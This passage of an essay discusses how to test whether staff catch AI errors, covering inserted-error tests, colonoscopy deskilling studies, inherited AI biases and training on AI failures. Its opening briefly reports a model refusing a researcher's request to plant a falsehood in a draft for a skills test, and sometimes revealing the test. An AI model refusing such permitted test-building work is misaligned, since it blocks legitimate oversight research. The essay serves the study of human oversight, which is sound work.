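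Airports do this with Threat Image Projection. Peh and colleagues do it in the part of their skills test where candidates check an AI's draft. They first told the model to include a falsehood, but it refused, and sometimes it revealed the test by explaining why. Now a program inserts the errors after the model replies. The errors imitate two kinds common in machine-written summaries: claims the source doesn't support and omissions of relevant information.

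A test that counts only the errors people catch rewards those who reject everything. Peh and colleagues therefore include true but surprising statements alongside the false ones, and mark candidates on whether they leave the true ones alone. For a sepsis system, the equivalent would be a correct alert for a patient who looks well.

The tester also has to know whether an AI could pass the test by itself. When Peh and colleagues gave their model both a faulty draft and its source, it corrected all the errors in each of 15 runs. If staff can paste a case into a chatbot, their scores may reflect the chatbot's ability rather than their own judgement. The tester can check this by running the AI alone on each test case, but a few runs are weak evidence. After five failures in a row, the AI's true success rate could still be as high as 45%, and it takes 29 straight failures to bring that upper limit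 below 10%.

Tests that use inserted errors can mislead even when nobody cheats. Inserted errors may be easier or harder to spot than natural ones. They also make errors more common. If 1,000 recommendations contain 10 natural errors, adding 50 wrong recommendations raises the error rate from 1% to almost 6%. People who see errors that often may check more carefully than usual, so the test could overstate how many they catch on an ordinary day. Comparing how often people catch inserted errors with how often they catch the natural errors found in audits would show how far the two rates differ.

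The main ethical objection to these tests is that somebody might act on a false recommendation. A hospital should therefore use only old cases, kept apart from live ones, and reveal the answer as soon as the doctor has decided. A bank can add a fictional application to the queue with less danger, provided the software stops the loan before any money moves. Both kinds of test take time from real patients and customers, so neither should use more cases than it needs to answer the question.

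Inserted errors also deceive the staff. Managers should tell them that some cases are tests and how the results will be used, but not which cases are tests. If staff are reprimanded for missing an error, they will protect themselves by overriding the AI more often, which changes the behaviour the test is meant to measure.

### Does skill fade? The colonoscopy studies

Few studies have tested how well professionals work without AI after they start using it. Financial professionals report knowing less about their customers, but self-reports are weaker evidence than measured performance. The best measurements come from colonoscopy, where doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI can mark suspected growths on the screen during the examination. The adenoma detection rate is the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

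Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres that introduced such a system in late 2021. Each doctor had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. After the introduction, the date of the examination determined whether the AI was on or off. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the introduction and the three months after. The detection rate fell from 28.4% of 795 patients to 22.4% of 648, and the fall remained after they adjusted for the patients' age and sex.

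One possible explanation is that the doctors had begun to wait for the AI's marks. Budzyń and colleagues cite an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved less during colonoscopy when the AI was on. In another, people reading mammograms detected less when they merely expected AI support.

But other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, so the centres took more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani suggested that the heavier workload might explain the fall. Osmani also doubted that doctors with an average of 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months, and thought they might only have changed their habits.

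Some of the study's other figures support this caution. Even with the AI on, the centres found adenomas in only 25.3% of patients in the second period, a lower rate than they had achieved without it in the first. Perhaps the doctors had lost more skill than the AI could make up for. Or perhaps the new patients had fewer adenomas or the doctors were more hurried, in which case the AI didn't cause the drop. The number of advanced adenomas found per colonoscopy hardly changed, and these adenomas matter more for cancer. Rates also fell furthest at the two centres where they had started highest, as one would expect if those early results had been partly luck.

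Buijsman, who co-wrote the proposal on role specification and defeaters, also co-wrote a letter responding to the study. In that letter, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) accept that the doctors changed but call the change "skill reallocation". When a tool reliably takes over part of a task, people practise that part less and attend to something else, such as exposing the whole lining of the bowel. On this view, the change is unsafe only if the hospital fails to preserve the skills people need when the AI fails. The Polish study can't confirm that the doctors used the freed attention well, since it did not even record how long they spent inspecting the bowel. In their reply, its researchers say they designed the study to generate hypotheses.

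A Norwegian trial has since found no clear loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they used AI, while they used it and after it was removed. They measured how often a doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
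|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group's results differed significantly before and after AI, once adjusted for differences between patients. Three of the experienced doctors got worse and three got better.

The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when the researchers measured their unaided work, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it altogether. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may therefore be temporary. A temporary loss would fit a habit of waiting for the AI's marks better than a loss of knowledge. Alternatively, the experienced Norwegian doctors may never have relied on the AI, since it didn't raise their detection rate.

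The Norwegian result is also less reassuring than it looks. For the experienced doctors, statistical uncertainty leaves room for a fall to about 23%, nearly as large as the one in Poland. Three of the less experienced doctors did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase. The less experienced group had by then been in the study for almost two years on average, so improvement from ordinary practice may have hidden a loss.

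*Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial, describes a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues at a single centre. Doctors' results without AI did not decline, and those who had been good at finding adenomas from the start got better. Some of the researchers had developed the AI system, and here too the doctors could have improved over those years anyway. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, report that trainees who learned with AI later performed better colonoscopies, but the study followed only six doctors.

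*Augmentation or erosion?* classes the Polish finding as a "signal", its term for a result from a single study or a design open to other explanations. Its nine main studies do not include the Norwegian trial, which makes the Polish finding look less contested than it is. Together, these studies show that skill loss is a real possibility but leave open how common it is and how long it lasts. They also all concern one visual task, so they do not show whether a doctor who weighs up a complicated history, or a loan officer who questions a shopkeeper, would keep or lose skill in the same way.

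### Errors that outlast the AI

People can also learn an AI's mistakes. In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* (2023), Vicente and Matute had people classify images in a simulated medical task, some with help from an AI that made systematic errors. Those who had its help tended to follow its errors, and they continued to make the same errors when they later did the task without it.

The task was artificial, and experienced clinicians may be harder to mislead. But the result shows that the average score on a test of unaided work can stay almost the same while more of the errors occur in the cases the AI used to get wrong. A hospital should therefore score those cases separately and, if it can, compare its staff with people who never used the system. It should also correct every inserted error promptly, because staff might otherwise learn the mistake the test was meant to detect.

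Inherited errors would also weaken the human check where it is most needed. A doctor who has learned from a system to overlook a certain kind of fracture will agree with the system about such fractures even if she records her answer first, so her answer is not an independent check.

### Choosing a remedy

Different results call for different remedies.

| Test result | Likely problem | What to try first |
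|---|---|---|
| People do well alone but miss the AI's errors | The recommendation draws them away from right answers | Show it later, and check that they have enough time |
| They do worse than before, both alone and with the AI | They have lost skill | Practice with feedback |
| They tell right from wrong fairly well but override too much or too little | Their threshold doesn't suit the stakes | Explain the costs of each mistake and the AI's record |
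| Alone, they repeat the AI's typical errors | They have learned its mistakes | Fix the system, then retrain people on those cases |

### Working without the AI

Van de Sande and colleagues recommend scheduling periods with the AI switched off, in routine work or in simulation, and auditing results with and without it separately. None of these studies tested whether such periods protect skill.

The Polish study gives a reason to doubt that regular work without AI preserves skill. After AI was introduced, the doctors did 648 of 1,382 colonoscopies (47%) without it. If they lost skill, working without AI almost half the time was not enough to prevent it. Unlike deliberate practice, though, an ordinary colonoscopy gives no feedback on what the doctor missed.

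Switching the AI off also deprives patients of its help, and the Norwegian figures suggest that this matters most when the doctor is less experienced. Less experienced doctors found polyps in about 8 more patients per 100 with the AI than they had before it, while experienced doctors found no more. Trainees may therefore need practice without the AI most, even though their patients would lose the most from it. A clinic could let trainees practise on recordings. It could also run the AI silently and show its marks only after the trainee had inspected each section of the bowel, which would provide the missing feedback while still giving the patient the AI's help.

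### Training on the system's errors

Another idea is to show people how the AI fails. General instruction may not be enough, since *Augmentation or erosion?* reports a trial in which wrong AI advice still misled physicians trained in AI literacy. A study by He and colleagues tested a more specific approach. In it, 234 people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, with an AI that was right on 8 of every 10. Participants answered, saw the AI's answer with the words that had influenced it highlighted, and answered again.

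Between two rounds of ten reviews, three of the four groups trained on eight more reviews, and the AI was wrong on half of them. For each one, participants corrected the highlighting where it seemed misleading, said whether the AI was right, and then learned the correct answer. The fourth group judged the same eight reviews without feedback.

| Trained groups | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
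| Correct final answers | 67% | 63% |
| Switched to the AI when it was right and they were wrong (RAIR) | 38% | 30% |
| Kept their answer when they were right and the AI was wrong (RSR) | 64% | 61% |

The trained groups relied on the AI less, but they became no better at resisting its errors. They could hardly tell good advice from bad at any point. Before training, they switched to the AI's answer in 38% of the cases where it would have corrected them and in 36% of those where it would have misled them. Their override rate would have risen after training, and this might have been mistaken for more active judgement.

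The training may not have caused the fall. He and colleagues found no significant difference between the four groups in how their reliance changed, and participants may have been tired after most of an hour on hotel reviews. Each round also contained only two wrong recommendations, so RSR depends on very few cases per person.

The choice of task probably matters too. People are little better than chance at spotting fake hotel reviews, so even someone who knows that the AI makes mistakes has no good way to recognise them. He and colleagues suggest that seeing the AI's weaknesses early made people underrate it. Both before and after the training, participants thought it was right on about 6 reviews in 10, when it was actually right on 8 in 10.

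Training should teach people to recognise the specific conditions under which a system fails, such as a missing test result or a kind of patient it has rarely seen. It should also include the AI's successes in realistic proportion. For example, a radiologist who studies a system's fifty worst mistakes needs to know how many thousands of scans they came from.
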